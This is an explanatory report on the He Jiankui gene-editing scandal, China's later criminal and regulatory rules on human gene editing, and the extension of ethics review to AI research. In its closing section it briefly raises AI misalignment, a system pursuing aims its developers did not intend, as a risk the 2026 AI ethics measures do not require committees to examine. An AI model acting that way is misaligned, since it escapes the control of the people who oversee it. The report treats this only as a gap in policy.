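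He Jiankui's funding might also have raised questions, because a public funding agency can demand to see ethical approval and check whether it is genuine. But according to the investigators, he raised the funds himself. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that he sat on the boards of companies in Guangdong and Beijing, and that the court later found he had gone into embryo editing after learning it could be profitable. The published summary of the investigation names no backers and gives no sums. The provincial government had an obvious interest in finding that no public money was involved, and outsiders can't check whether that finding was right.

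Finally, some people knew about the work and did not raise a public alarm. He Jiankui's team members knew at least part of what they were doing, and he had confided in several scientists in the United States, some of whom told him they disapproved. It isn't obvious whom a foreign scientist should have called, and Chinese colleagues would have been accusing a well-connected researcher on uncertain evidence. Other experts had little chance to notice because he never published his animal experiments. The three bioethicists think those experts would have kept an eye on him if he had.

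### Four days in November

The story broke on 25 November 2018 in the United States (26 November in China). He Jiankui announced the births in an online video. The website of the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, first presented the births as a Chinese breakthrough in preventing AIDS, then deleted the article. Whoever published it presumably saw a world first by a Chinese scientist and did not know that the health ministry had banned the procedure.

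Chinese scientists reacted faster than the government. Later on 26 November, 122 of them published a statement condemning the experiment, and hundreds more signed it over the next few days. They called it a "major blow to the image and development of Chinese life sciences" (translation quoted in *The trust game*, Braun and Meacham, 2019). They were plainly worried about their own reputations as well as the children, but this made the condemnation more credible to officials who cared about China's standing in science. He Jiankui's university also condemned him, and the authorities began an investigation.

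He Jiankui said nothing in public on the 27th. The next day he defended his work at an international gene-editing summit in Hong Kong and revealed that a second woman was pregnant, so the authorities were now dealing with a continuing case.

On 29 November China's vice-minister of science and technology said that the experiment had broken Chinese rules and that the ministry had ordered those involved to stop their scientific work. Unlike the nuclear halt of 2011, this order applied to particular people rather than a whole field, so other Chinese laboratories could continue to edit embryos for research. A narrow halt was reasonable if He Jiankui was an exception, but the government imposed it before investigators had found out whether he was.

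### The findings and the closed trial

The Guangdong investigators announced their preliminary findings on 21 January 2019, eight weeks after the news broke, whereas the report on the Wenzhou train crash had taken five months. The investigators concluded that He Jiankui had deliberately evaded supervision in pursuit of "personal fame and gain", and promised punishment for him and other people and organisations involved. The university dismissed him the same day, according to Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*. China's National Health Commission condemned the research as a serious breach of law and ethics in *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019).

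None of the rules on embryo editing created a criminal offence, so it was unclear what crime He Jiankui had committed. Prosecutors settled on illegal medical practice, which means treating patients without being a qualified doctor. On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen convicted He, Zhang and Qin, who had all pleaded guilty.

| | Prison sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Three years | 3 million yuan |
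| Zhang Renli | Two years | 1 million yuan |
| Qin Jinzhou | 18 months, suspended for two years | 500,000 yuan |

He Jiankui's three-year sentence was the longest the offence allowed unless a patient had suffered serious harm. His fine was a hundred times the maximum for a clinic under the 2001 measures. The authorities also banned him from reproductive medicine for life, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies*. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* reports that Chinese scientists expected the punishments to deter others. They were probably right about anyone who planned to announce the results.

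The charge fit the case poorly, though, because it depended on the three men's lack of medical qualifications. A licensed doctor who did the same thing might have escaped it. Prosecutors would then have had to prove malpractice, which requires a patient's death or grave harm, and any damage from an edited gene may take years to appear. According to the Hastings Center's essay, it is therefore doubtful that a team of doctors would have been convicted. The legislature later created a specific offence for implanting edited embryos.

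The public learned little from the case. The court held the trial behind closed doors to protect the privacy of those involved, according to a Xinhua report cited in GEN's *CRISPR babies researcher He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison*. The families had a strong claim to privacy, especially because publicity could harm the children more easily than most witnesses. But a court can withhold names and still publish its reasoning. Lei and Qiu (2020) complain in *Chinese Bioethicists* that the court itself released nothing, leaving even specialists to interpret the ambiguous wording of a news agency report.

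### A lone offender or a weak system

The investigators presented the affair as the work of a man who broke the rules and deceived the people around him. Much of this is convincing. Forging a certificate and swapping blood samples are deliberate fraud, and many research systems would be vulnerable to someone willing to do both. Chinese scientists condemned him within a day, so he can't have been following accepted practice. Many of his colleagues had the same tools and worked under the same weak rules, but no Chinese scientist is publicly known to have produced gene-edited babies before him.

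He Jiankui did not act entirely alone, since the court convicted two accomplices and the investigators described a larger team. But the investigators had reason to prefer the explanation that one man had deceived everybody. It made the provincial health department, the hospital and the university his victims, so nobody had to ask whether they had been doing their jobs. The official report on the Wenzhou crash held 54 people responsible, many of them officials, whereas Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) names no official or institution that had failed to supervise him.

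Critics of the system start with its incentives. Li describes gene editing as a strategic technology for the Chinese government, which in 2016 called for breakthroughs in genomics and precision medicine. That year Chinese doctors began the world's first clinical trial of CRISPR in people, and He Jiankui started his project. He wanted fame, which a scientist could win by doing something first, and he briefly got it on the *People's Daily* website.

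The critics' second complaint, about enforcement, is stronger. Peng and colleagues argue that Chinese ethics review existed "in name only", because committees lacked legal authority and researchers had little to fear from ignoring them. They also think a local committee should not decide whether anyone should edit embryos intended for birth. They note that a comparable trial in the United States would normally have needed review by two national bodies as well as the local institution. The Hastings Center's essay calls many Chinese ethics committees "mere formalities".

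He Jiankui's character is a better explanation than national competition for why he went ahead when thousands of other ambitious scientists did not. But weak supervision, not character, explains why he was able to continue for twenty months, through eight couples and two pregnancies, without any authority noticing. A determined liar might have got past a stricter system too, but he would probably have had to deceive more people, and one of them might have checked.

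The 2003 ban was therefore a poor example of advance restraint. It probably did restrain scientists who respected it, including those who worked only on embryos that could never become babies. But one scientist was willing to break it, and the ban had no effect on him until he told the world what he had done. If he had kept quiet, the children might have grown up without any regulator knowing about them.

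More recent cases suggest that supervision of experimental gene therapy is still weak. *Governing at speed?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the death of a six-year-old girl seven days after an experimental gene-editing treatment at a Shanghai hospital. Less than two weeks after the first reports of her death, journalists revealed that a boy with muscular dystrophy had died in another trial, which nobody had disclosed. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* reports that an investigation found the girl's condition had not been life-threatening, and that the scientist lost his job. Unlike He Jiankui's experiment, these treatments were for sick children and did not involve embryos. But as in his case, the public learned of the danger from the press, this time after children had died.

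### He Jiankui after prison

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. In addition to the ban on reproductive medicine, he could not apply for public research funding or for permits to study human genetic material, but he was not forbidden to do science. Hong Kong's government cancelled his new work visa in February 2023 after he publicised it.

By January 2026 he was living in a government-backed research centre north of Beijing and giving interviews. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн* (2026), which relays his interview with The New York Times, reports that an unnamed sponsor was paying for his spacious apartment and a bodyguard. He said he was editing genes in a Beijing laboratory again, to find ways to prevent Alzheimer's disease, which his mother has, and an inherited form of muscular dystrophy. He also said he was working only with mice, and that a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen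 had recently offered him a job. He is the only source for most of this.

He Jiankui could not travel abroad because the authorities had taken his passport. Liberty Times' *滿血復活？首創「基改嬰兒」賀建奎* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same interview, quotes Benjamin Hurlbut, an American scholar who has known him for years, as surprised that a country so practised at censorship had given him so much freedom. Hurlbut's explanation is that the authorities now see He Jiankui as a potential asset in China's competition with the West. That is plausible, but they may simply think he is easier to watch in Beijing than in a foreign laboratory, which would lead to much the same treatment.

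He Jiankui has not apologised. He told the newspaper that he had been ahead of his time, but said that any scientist who edits embryos to raise intelligence should go to prison. He cited a Chinese opinion survey showing strong support for gene editing to prevent disease. Holod's *Китайский «доктор Франкенштейн» назвал лидера в области генной инженерии* (2026) adds that he sees China's newest rules on biomedical research as a sign that the country is opening up to such work, although the rules still prohibit changing the DNA of human reproductive cells.

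## China's rules on human gene editing since 2019

On 26 February 2019, three months after He Jiankui announced the births, the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, published a draft regulation on new medical technologies. The draft would have required hospitals to get the state's permission before trying gene editing on anyone. The State Council eventually adopted such a regulation, but it took effect only on 1 May 2026, and it lets a hospital start a study with the consent of its own committees. In the meantime, the national legislature had made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Chinese law is now much stricter about what He Jiankui did, but less strict about other gene-editing experiments than the ministry first planned.

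### The rules in order

| In force | Text | Legal force | Effect on gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Draft regulation of February 2019 | None | Would have required state approval for clinical research |
| June 2020 | Law on basic healthcare | Law | Penalises health workers who breach ethics in medical research |
| January 2021 | Civil Code, Article 1009 | Law | Sets general limits on research with human genes and embryos |
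| March 2021 | Criminal Law, Amendment XI | Law | Makes implanting an edited embryo a crime |
| April 2021 | Biosecurity Law | Law | Requires ethics review and allows heavy fines |
| February 2023 | Measures on ethics review | Joint notice of four agencies | Extends ethics review to universities and research institutes |
| July 2024 | Guideline on genome-editing research | Guideline, without penalties | Rejects germline trials for now |
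| May 2026 | Order 818 | State Council regulation | Governs clinical research and clinical use |

The legislature moved faster than the ministry, and by August 2019 it was debating penalties for health workers who do unethical research. China Daily's *Tougher ethical standards to establish for medical research* (2019) linked the proposal to the gene-editing case.

The new crime is the most important of these changes. Article 336-1 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime, in "serious" circumstances, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. The penalty is a fine and up to three years in prison, or three to seven years if the circumstances are "especially serious".

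A licensed doctor can now go to prison for implanting a gene-edited embryo, and prosecutors no longer have to show that a patient was harmed. The ordinary maximum is still three years, the sentence He Jiankui received, so anyone who repeated his experiment could get a longer sentence only if a court found the case especially serious. Scientists may still edit embryos in a dish for research, because the crime begins only with implantation.

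Article 1009 of the Civil Code is much vaguer. It requires researchers who work with human genes or embryos to obey the law and other state rules, and not to endanger health, violate ethics or harm the public interest. It carries no penalty of its own. Its main use is probably to give the ministry's 2003 ban on editing embryos for reproduction some support in national law, which a ministry needs to restrict people's rights.

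Under the Biosecurity Law, clinical research on new biomedical technologies must pass an ethics review and take place in a suitable hospital. Anyone who works on a biotechnology the state has banned faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if the work was very profitable, and exclusion from the field for ten years to life. But the law does not require state approval for clinical research, which left the State Council free to drop such a requirement later.

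The health, education and science ministries and the traditional medicine administration issued measures on ethics review, the *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), which cover research on people at hospitals, universities, research institutes "and so on". Wei and Xu (2024), in *解读《涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法》发展负责任研究与创新*, note that the measures extend review to more institutions and more types of research. Universities such as He Jiankui's now have their own ethics duties and can't leave them all to a hospital.

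The 2024 guideline addresses germline editing directly. Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*, a repost of a South China Morning Post report, lists the conditions for considering such research. Scientists would have to solve the safety problems and weigh the alternatives, society would have to reach a broad consensus, and the authorities would have to supervise strictly. These are close to the conditions that scientists agreed on at the 2015 summit. "Ban" is too strong a word for a guideline without penalties, but the 2003 norms and the 2021 criminal provision already prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

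The guideline also covers editing that children can't inherit. According to China Daily's *Guideline sets ethical rules for human genome editing research*, researchers first need evidence from animals or laboratory tests, and anyone editing the body cells of a fetus must consider whether the change might become heritable. The science ministry has since added guidelines on human genetic data. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines to regulate human genetic data research* (2026) describes them as a way to protect research participants.

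### The 2019 draft compared with Order 818

The ministry's draft, *生物医学新技术临床应用管理条例（征求意见稿）* (2019), had 63 articles, and the public had until 27 March 2019 to comment, according to Lexis China's *NHC Seeks Comments on Administrative Regulations for the Clinical Application* (2019). The final text is the State Council's *生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例* (2025), which lawyers call Order 818. Both apply to new medical techniques that act on human cells or molecules, expressly including work on eggs, sperm and embryos that will develop in the body. Numbers in brackets below refer to articles. A "top hospital" is a tertiary Class A hospital, the highest ordinary grade in China.

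| | Draft of February 2019 | Order 818 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start a study | A top hospital; universities and institutes must work through one (12, 23) | Any legal person established in China, including a company, working with a top hospital (10–12) |
| First review | The hospital's academic and ethics committees (16) | The same (14) |
| State approval for research | Required from the province for low and medium risks, and from the ministry for high risks, including gene editing (7, 17–18) | Not required; the hospital files the study with the ministry within five working days of the committees' approval (15) |
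| Power to stop a study | The authorities can refuse it beforehand, for example because its funding is unclear (21) | The ministry evaluates filed studies, may suspend them, and must end any with major risks (17) |
| Major changes to the plan | New state approval (26) | Approval by the committees and a new filing (18) |
| State approval for clinical use | Required from the ministry, after a first review by the province (40) | Required from the ministry alone (29–31) |
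| Basic fine for the hospital | 50,000 to 100,000 yuan for unapproved research (50) | 500,000 to 5 million yuan for research that has not passed review, and 1 million to 10 million for banned research (43–44) |

The draft would have given officials up to 60 days to examine a high-risk study, and no patient could have joined until they agreed. Under Order 818, the study may begin as soon as the two committees have passed it, even before the hospital has filed it. The ministry then has experts evaluate the file, but no article sets a deadline. The hospital may treat someone before the evaluation is finished, and the effects of a gene edit are usually permanent. The ministry can correct or halt a filed study, as Xinhua's October 2025 summary emphasises, but this may come too late for the first patient.

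Order 818 is still stricter than the 2018 system. A hospital's ethics committee could approve a gene-editing trial on its own then too, but the ministry had no comparable duty to examine each study afterwards. The hospital now has to submit its research plan, the committees' opinions, its laboratory and animal results and proof of where the money comes from, which would at least have prompted questions about He Jiankui's private funding.

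Unlike the approval rules, the penalties became stricter after the 2019 draft. In its explanation of that draft, the ministry said existing penalties were too weak to deter anyone, yet the draft's top basic fine for a hospital was only about a third of the value of the package He Jiankui offered each couple. Order 818's highest basic fine is a hundred times the draft's. It matches the fine for banned biotechnology in the Biosecurity Law, so the State Council may simply have copied it.

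A later draft, in circulation by September 2019, still required state approval. It was stricter than either text in one useful respect, because anyone who supplied human cells, lent a laboratory or helped recruit volunteers had to check that the study had been approved. Those who didn't check faced a penalty of up to 100,000 yuan. Order 818 only requires the hospital to tell such helpers about the study and whether it has been filed. They have no duty to check, so a dishonest researcher could lie to them.

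### Why it took seven years

The government has not publicly explained the delay, and some of the likely reasons have little to do with gene-edited babies. From January 2020 the health ministry was dealing with the pandemic. By April 2021 the legislature had also created the new crime and the heavy fines, so the ministry no longer needed its regulation to punish anyone who repeated He Jiankui's experiment. It still had to regulate ordinary research, which was less urgent and more complicated.

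The most complicated part was separating medical techniques from drugs. The drug regulator is in charge when a company sells an edited gene as a product, but a hospital editing one patient's cells looks more like a medical procedure, which the health ministry oversees. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Takeaways on China’s Regulations on the Clinical Study and Clinical Translation*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, observe that the drug rules kept improving while the rules on techniques fell behind. Order 818 leaves the boundary to later guidance, which the ministry issued only on 28 April 2026, three days before the order took effect.

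The retreat from state approval is easier to explain. When the scandal broke in November 2018, the health ministry had just revised its rules to make hospitals primarily responsible for managing the medical techniques they use (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2019, *Development and evolution of medical technology management in China*). The State Council had been cutting approvals in other fields since at least 2012. The February 2019 draft went against both policies, probably only because officials were alarmed.

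Scientists had also objected to the burden of getting approvals. Normile (2019), in *China tightens its regulation of some human gene editing, labeling it ‘high-risk’*, quotes an oncologist working on a trial of edited immune cells who welcomed clearer rules, but also reports worries about the burden on less controversial research. The draft listed many technologies as high-risk. BioWorld's *Chinese regulators issue new rules after CRISPR scandal wake up call* mentions stem cells, cloning and assisted reproduction as well as gene editing. Tang Li of Fudan University thought that tighter oversight might slow or even halt some Chinese research, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *China tightens gene-editing regulations in wake of CRISPR baby scandal* (2019).

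Before the State Council acted, the island province of Hainan tried out a commercial version. In November 2024 its legislature adopted rules that allowed hospitals in a medical tourism zone to offer new cell and gene treatments once officials had approved them. The zone had approved 29 such projects by April 2026, according to a later note from the same law firm, *重磅生物医学新技术/IIT 新规（818 号令）正式生效* (顾, 郑 and colleagues, 2026). So the national regulation began as a response to a scandal, but the officials who finished it also wanted a biotechnology industry.

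### A restraint that opens a market

A new approval requirement can loosen the rules if the activity was previously forbidden. Under the 2015 stem cell rules, for example, a hospital could not offer a treatment to patients even after a successful study. Gu and colleagues explain that companies therefore had to register their treatments as drugs. Order 818 allows the ministry to approve a new technique for clinical use, and hospitals may then charge for it.

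Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026), written for foreign drug companies, presents the order as opening a second route to market. Registering a drug typically takes five to eight years, and the firm expects some treatments to reach patients years earlier by the new route. It infers that the government wants to help patients with rare diseases and advanced cancer, keep Chinese inventions from being licensed abroad too early, and compete with similar schemes in Japan and South Korea. By contrast, officials in a Huanqiu report on the order (2025) list controlling risks first, then supporting innovation, then making institutions take responsibility.

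The rules in the health ministry's gazette for April 2026 make the new route narrower than the law firm's summary suggests. A technique must be highly personalised or treat a rare disease, and no drug that works in a similar way may already be on sale in China or in a late-stage trial. Several hospitals must test the technique independently and get consistent results. Anything that meets the definition of a medical device must go through the device regulator instead, which could exclude many of the brain-computer interfaces that Morgan Lewis lists among the likely beneficiaries.

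Even after approval, only the hospitals that took part in the research may use the technique at first. This restriction lasts five years for high-risk techniques, three for medium-risk and one for low-risk, and hospitals have to report every case to the province. In its explanation of the rules, the ministry says that new techniques often go from invention to human trials quickly, so some dangers may not have appeared by the time of approval.

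A company that can manufacture its treatment in quantity will therefore often still prefer to register it as a drug, because it can then sell it nationwide and perhaps get it covered by public insurance. The new route suits treatments that a hospital makes for one patient at a time. 顾 and colleagues also warn that slower companies could lose their chance to apply, because the ministry may take similar techniques off the list for new studies once one team's technique or drug has been approved.

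Hospitals that expect revenue from a treatment have a reason to follow the rules, because a hospital that skips the ethics review can lose its licence and its right to do research. But the expected revenue also encourages hospitals to approve their own studies, since a hospital may design a trial, have its own committees judge it, and later earn fees from the treatment.

### He Jiankui's experiment in a top hospital today

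Suppose that a scientist openly proposed the same experiment to a top hospital in 2026.

1. *He would need a doctor to lead it.* He Jiankui is a biophysicist. Under Order 818, the head of the study has to be a licensed doctor with a senior title who mainly practises at that hospital. The scientist's university or company could still sponsor the work.
2. *The team would need evidence that the technique was safe.* It would have to come from laboratory and animal research. For work on embryos, the ministry's guidance also asks for a full case that the technique is safe for the resulting children. CRISPR's off-target changes and mosaic embryos would make this very hard.
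3. *The hospital's committees would have to refuse.* Article 9 forbids clinical research on any technique that the state has banned or that raises major ethical problems. The 2003 norms rule out both the editing and IVF for couples like He Jiankui's volunteers.
4. *If the committees approved it anyway, the ministry should notice.* The hospital would have to send in the plan within five working days. The ministry's list of techniques for filing includes an embryo category, but it covers ways of helping eggs and embryos to mature, not editing them. Preparing a woman for egg collection and growing an embryo for transfer usually takes about three weeks. Officials would probably read the file in that time, though no rule obliges them to.
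5. *If the team implanted an embryo, its members could go to prison.* The hospital would face a fine of at least 1 million yuan and a five-year ban from such research. Those responsible would face personal fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan and exclusion from the field for ten years to life.

An honest applicant would almost certainly fail at the third step. But He Jiankui relied on forgery and inside help, and someone who copied him would skip the filing and present the embryos to the hospital as ordinary IVF. Order 818 would do little to expose this person unless a colleague became suspicious.

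The order does at least make it safer for that colleague to speak up. Health departments must publish an address and telephone number for reports, keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, and reward them if the report proves true. No comparable protection clearly applied to He Jiankui's team members.

### The same experiment in a private clinic

A small private clinic could not lawfully host the experiment, because it isn't a top hospital. A clinic willing to break the law would have no reason to ask for permission, so neither a committee nor the ministry would see the plan.

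The authorities would then depend on a tip from an employee, a patient or a supplier, or on a local inspection. Once they suspected something, Order 818 would allow health inspectors to enter the premises, copy medical records and accounts, seize equipment and seal the site. Inspectors could prevent a pregnancy if they arrived before an embryo transfer, but after that the authorities could only punish the people involved.

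The punishments would apply to a clinic or company as well as to a hospital. The order's Chinese text names no particular offender, so anyone who conducts banned research can be fined. An English translation adds the words "medical institution" to the main penalty articles, which makes other businesses seem exempt. The new crime also covers anyone who implants an edited embryo, with or without a medical licence.

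The two cases therefore differ mostly in the chance of detection. In a top hospital, several people with something to lose have to review the plan first. In a clinic that ignores the rules, the first outsider involved might be a midwife, who would have no reason to suspect that anyone had edited the baby's genes.

### What the critics object to

Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, complained in 2023 that the new ethics measures did little about private ventures outside conventional scientific institutions. The wording supports her criticism, because the measures name hospitals, universities and research institutes but cover companies only with the words "and so on". Order 818 has since partly addressed this problem by exposing companies to the same fines.

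Improving supervision is harder than changing the fines. Article 40 tells the authorities in charge of universities and research institutes to supervise them and report violations to the health departments. A private company usually has no such authority above it. A county health department may inspect the company, but officials must first know that it is working on embryos.

The criminal threshold is also unclear. The Criminal Law does not define when implanting an edited embryo becomes "serious" or "especially serious". That could depend on the number of embryos, whether a child was born or harmed, profit or publicity. A court would very likely convict someone who repeated the whole experiment. The outcome is harder to predict for an embryologist who implanted a single embryo that did not develop, or for a team that edited sperm before fertilisation and argued that it had never edited an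 embryo. Vague terms may deter cautious scientists, but they are less likely to deter someone who already believes that he is doing the right thing.

The most serious objection concerns the ethics committees, because Order 818 relies on them more than the September 2019 draft did. Their members mostly work for the hospital whose research they judge, and may suffer for it later if they block a famous surgeon's project. The order partly meets Peng and colleagues' complaint that committees lacked legal authority, since research without a committee's approval can now cost a hospital 5 million yuan, but it does not make the committees independent. The draft required them to review research "independently". The final text omits the word, although other ethics rules may still require independent review.

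The girl who died after gene editing at a Shanghai hospital did not have a life-threatening condition. Under the first 2019 draft, the ministry's own reviewers would have had to consider, among other things, whether the risk was reasonable for such a patient before the hospital treated her. They might have got it wrong too, but they would not have been judging their employer's project. Under Order 818, the hospital's committees decide whether the risk is reasonable, and officials check the decision afterwards.

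The penalties for evading the filing requirement are mild. If a hospital has passed the ethics review but fails to file the study, the authorities first order it to file, and they fine it only if it misses the new deadline. If it files false documents, the fine is two to five times its illegal gains. But hospitals are not allowed to charge patients for taking part in research, so there may be no gains on which to base a fine. Other articles would cover the worst cases, such as a forged ethics approval, but a hospital that only wants to delay the ministry's evaluation risks little.

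### The case that China has become more cautious

In 2018, a clinic that edited embryos risked a fine of 30,000 yuan under the rules on assisted reproduction. The people responsible now risk prison and a lifetime ban from research, and the hospital can lose its licence. Hospitals must permanently keep records of any research that involves offspring, which matters because an inherited defect might appear only in a grandchild. They must also stop a study after a severe adverse reaction, and the ethics committee then decides whether it can continue. No State Council regulation previously contained these penalties or requirements.

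Order 818 began as a reaction to one experiment, but it also covers technologies that have caused no comparable scandal in China. The ministry's list of technologies that require a filing includes organs from gene-edited animals, viruses that attack tumours, and electrodes in the brain. For these, the rules come close to restraining research in advance, because researchers need two committees' approval and a filing even though nothing has gone publicly wrong.

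The case that China has become more cautious is convincing for embryo editing, but only half convincing for gene editing in patients. The ban on embryo editing is now part of the criminal law, three later texts support it, and nobody in the government appears to want to weaken it. For gene editing in patients, the state still requires its approval before a hospital starts selling a treatment to many people, but it dropped the plan to require approval before a hospital first tries one on a few. This might be a reasonable choice, because a faulty treatment in general use can harm far more people, and national review of every small study would cause delays for patients who have no other hope. However, the first patients depend heavily on the honesty and competence of one hospital.

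### Enforcement so far

Nobody is publicly known to have been convicted under the 2021 article for implanting an edited embryo. The law may have deterred people, or offenders may not have been caught. The courts have yet to show how they would apply the article.

Order 818 has been in force for only five months. Hospitals had until the end of May 2026 to file ongoing studies, and no fine or forced termination under the order is publicly known. The first useful evidence would be a case in which the ministry stopped a study after it was filed, particularly if the hospital's committees had approved it. The order requires the authorities to publish filed studies and punished violations, so outsiders should be able to learn of such a case without relying on a journalist to find it.

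He Jiankui, who says he is now studying muscular dystrophy in mice, may become a test case for the new rules. He believes they open the way to such research. That is largely true for patients, though not for embryos, because gene editing inside a patient's body is on the health ministry's list for filing. To try his treatment on a child, he would need a senior doctor to lead the study, a top hospital, evidence from animals and the consent of two committees. Someone else might also have to apply for permission to use human genetic material, because the authorities have barred him from applying. But the study could begin without the ministry's approval.

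## How ethics review spread from medicine to AI research

A Chinese company that wants to develop certain kinds of AI must first get approval from an ethics committee, much as a hospital does before it tries a new treatment on patients. This requirement dates from December 2023, when ten official bodies brought life sciences, medicine and AI under one system of ethics review. The system is partly a reaction to the scandal over He Jiankui's experiment on embryos, but no AI accident prompted it, so the same measures are closer to a precaution when applied to AI.

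### A national ethics committee

After the scandal, Huang Jiefu, a former vice-minister of health, proposed a national ethics committee and said that the top leadership had responded well. According to PharmaBoardroom's *China to Establish National Medical Ethics Committee Post CRISPR Controversy*, the committee would have included medical, legal and ethical experts as well as ordinary citizens, and would have overseen cloning as well as gene editing. The plan was still mainly for medicine.

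On 24 July 2019, eight months after He Jiankui announced the births, the party's commission for reform approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)* (2019). Xi Jinping heads that commission, which a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society calls the country's most powerful policymaking body. Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023) links the committee to the scandal and says the committee has since set up subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI. The committee guides policy and coordinates the ministries, but none of the later rules gives it a vote on individual projects.

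The scandal very probably affected the timing, but the idea for an ethics body was older. Zhai Xiaomei, an adviser to the health ministry on medical ethics, said there had "long been calls" for one (quoted in Wang 2019, *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech*).

AI ethics policy also had origins outside medicine. The science ministry had been coordinating the national AI plan since 2017, before the He Jiankui scandal. In September 2021 it published ethical norms for AI, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), which require that people be able to stop an AI system at any time, so that it always remains under human control. Such norms set standards for developers' conduct but don't require them to get approval for their work.

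Without the scandal, China would probably still have had ethical principles for AI. It is less likely that officials would have told AI companies to set up ethics committees like those in hospitals, at least so soon.

### The 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures

*Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), issued by the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, sets out the leadership's plan for ethics governance across all of science. The document isn't a law, but it carries great political weight because it comes from the top of both the party and the government. It requires organisations working in AI, like those in life sciences and medicine, to set up ethics committees. It also calls for a list of research with high ethical risks, and for outside experts to review the committees' decisions about that research.

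The opinions required a committee's approval for research on people or laboratory animals, but only a risk assessment "or review" for other research. A team training a model on text from the internet could therefore have assessed the risks itself and proceeded without a committee's approval.

From 1 December 2023, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) extended ethics review to projects that involve no people or animals but may pose ethical risks in areas such as health or public order. Nine other bodies signed the measures, including the health and industry ministries and the armed forces' science committee. The CAC did not, although it had led the drafting of China's AI rules until then. According to the accompanying notice, the party's Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the measures.

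Several provisions address what He Jiankui did. Forging an ethics approval is the first violation listed, and applicants must disclose their funding sources. The measures also explicitly mention companies, which the health ministry's ethics measures from earlier that year did not.

### The industry ministry's measures for AI

The 2023 measures apply to every science, so they contain little about AI in particular. In August 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft for AI alone, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). Ten bodies, this time including the CAC, issued the final text on 20 March 2026 (GMT8 Press, *Ethics requirements should be integrated throughout the entire process*, 2026). The measures took effect the same day, about two weeks before the ministry announced them. Zhu (2026), in *China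 Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, calls them China's first dedicated regulations of their kind.

The Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026), reprinted the official Chinese text, which differs from the draft in several places.

| | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that must have one under the 2023 measures |
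| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from expected use |
| Privacy | Not a separate topic of review | One of six topics |
| Service centres, which review projects for other organisations | Could review a project and then carry out the expert check on their own decision | May not do both for the same project |
| Laws named for penalties | The law on scientific progress | The same law, plus those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

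Most of the changes make the measures stricter. Under the draft, a company could have argued that it lacked the means to run a committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an English translation, slightly overstates the requirement when it concludes that every company developing AI must now have a committee. The 2023 measures require one only where an organisation's AI research touches ethically "sensitive" areas, a term they don't define.

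The change to the risk assessment goes the other way, and it may matter more than the rest. Applicants no longer have to raise the subject of misuse, which includes some of the worst things people could do with AI, such as breaking into computer networks. A committee can still ask about misuse, and under the 2022 opinions, scientists are still supposed to prevent it. In its published explanation of the measures, the ministry gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of AI's ethical risks.

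### How a project gets through review

1. *The developer assesses the risks.* If it finds that the project may pose ethical risks, the project leader applies to the organisation's committee, or to a service centre if there is no suitable committee.
2. *The project leader submits a plan.* It covers the algorithms, the sources of data, the testing methods, the funding and the expected users. It also includes plans for monitoring risks and for emergencies.
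3. *The committee decides, normally within 30 days.* It has at least seven members, with experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. At least five must attend, and two-thirds of those present must agree. At the smallest permitted meeting, two members can therefore withhold approval.
4. *Outside experts check the decision if the project is on a special list.* A province or a ministry appoints at least five specialists in the field, together with experts in ethics and law. Nobody from the original committee may take part.
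5. *The committee keeps watching.* It reviews the project again at least once a year, or every six months if the project is on the list, and may suspend or end it.

Two committee members can handle a case by themselves if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if a developer makes a small change to an approved project that doesn't worsen the balance of risks and benefits. AI companies often release new versions of a model and have an obvious reason to call each one a small change.

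The committee examines the project's benefit to people, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Controllability is the criterion most closely related to serious accidents. Under it, members have to ask whether the system will withstand extreme situations, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the developer has an emergency plan. No article requires members to ask about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, though they could choose to.

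### The list for outside experts

The 2023 list contains seven kinds of research, including basic research on changing the genes of human embryos. Three of the seven concern AI, and the industry ministry kept all three almost unchanged in 2026.

The first covers systems that join people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour, emotions or health. It would include a brain implant that treats depression, but might not include a chatbot that lonely people become attached to, since the chatbot isn't joined to anyone in the usual sense.

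The second covers models and applications with "the ability to mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness". This category probably reflects the party's fear of losing control over what people read and do. Taken literally, it includes almost any capable chatbot, because a system that can write a persuasive essay can also write propaganda. The Chinese text joins the two abilities with "and" rather than "or", but a good chatbot would have both.

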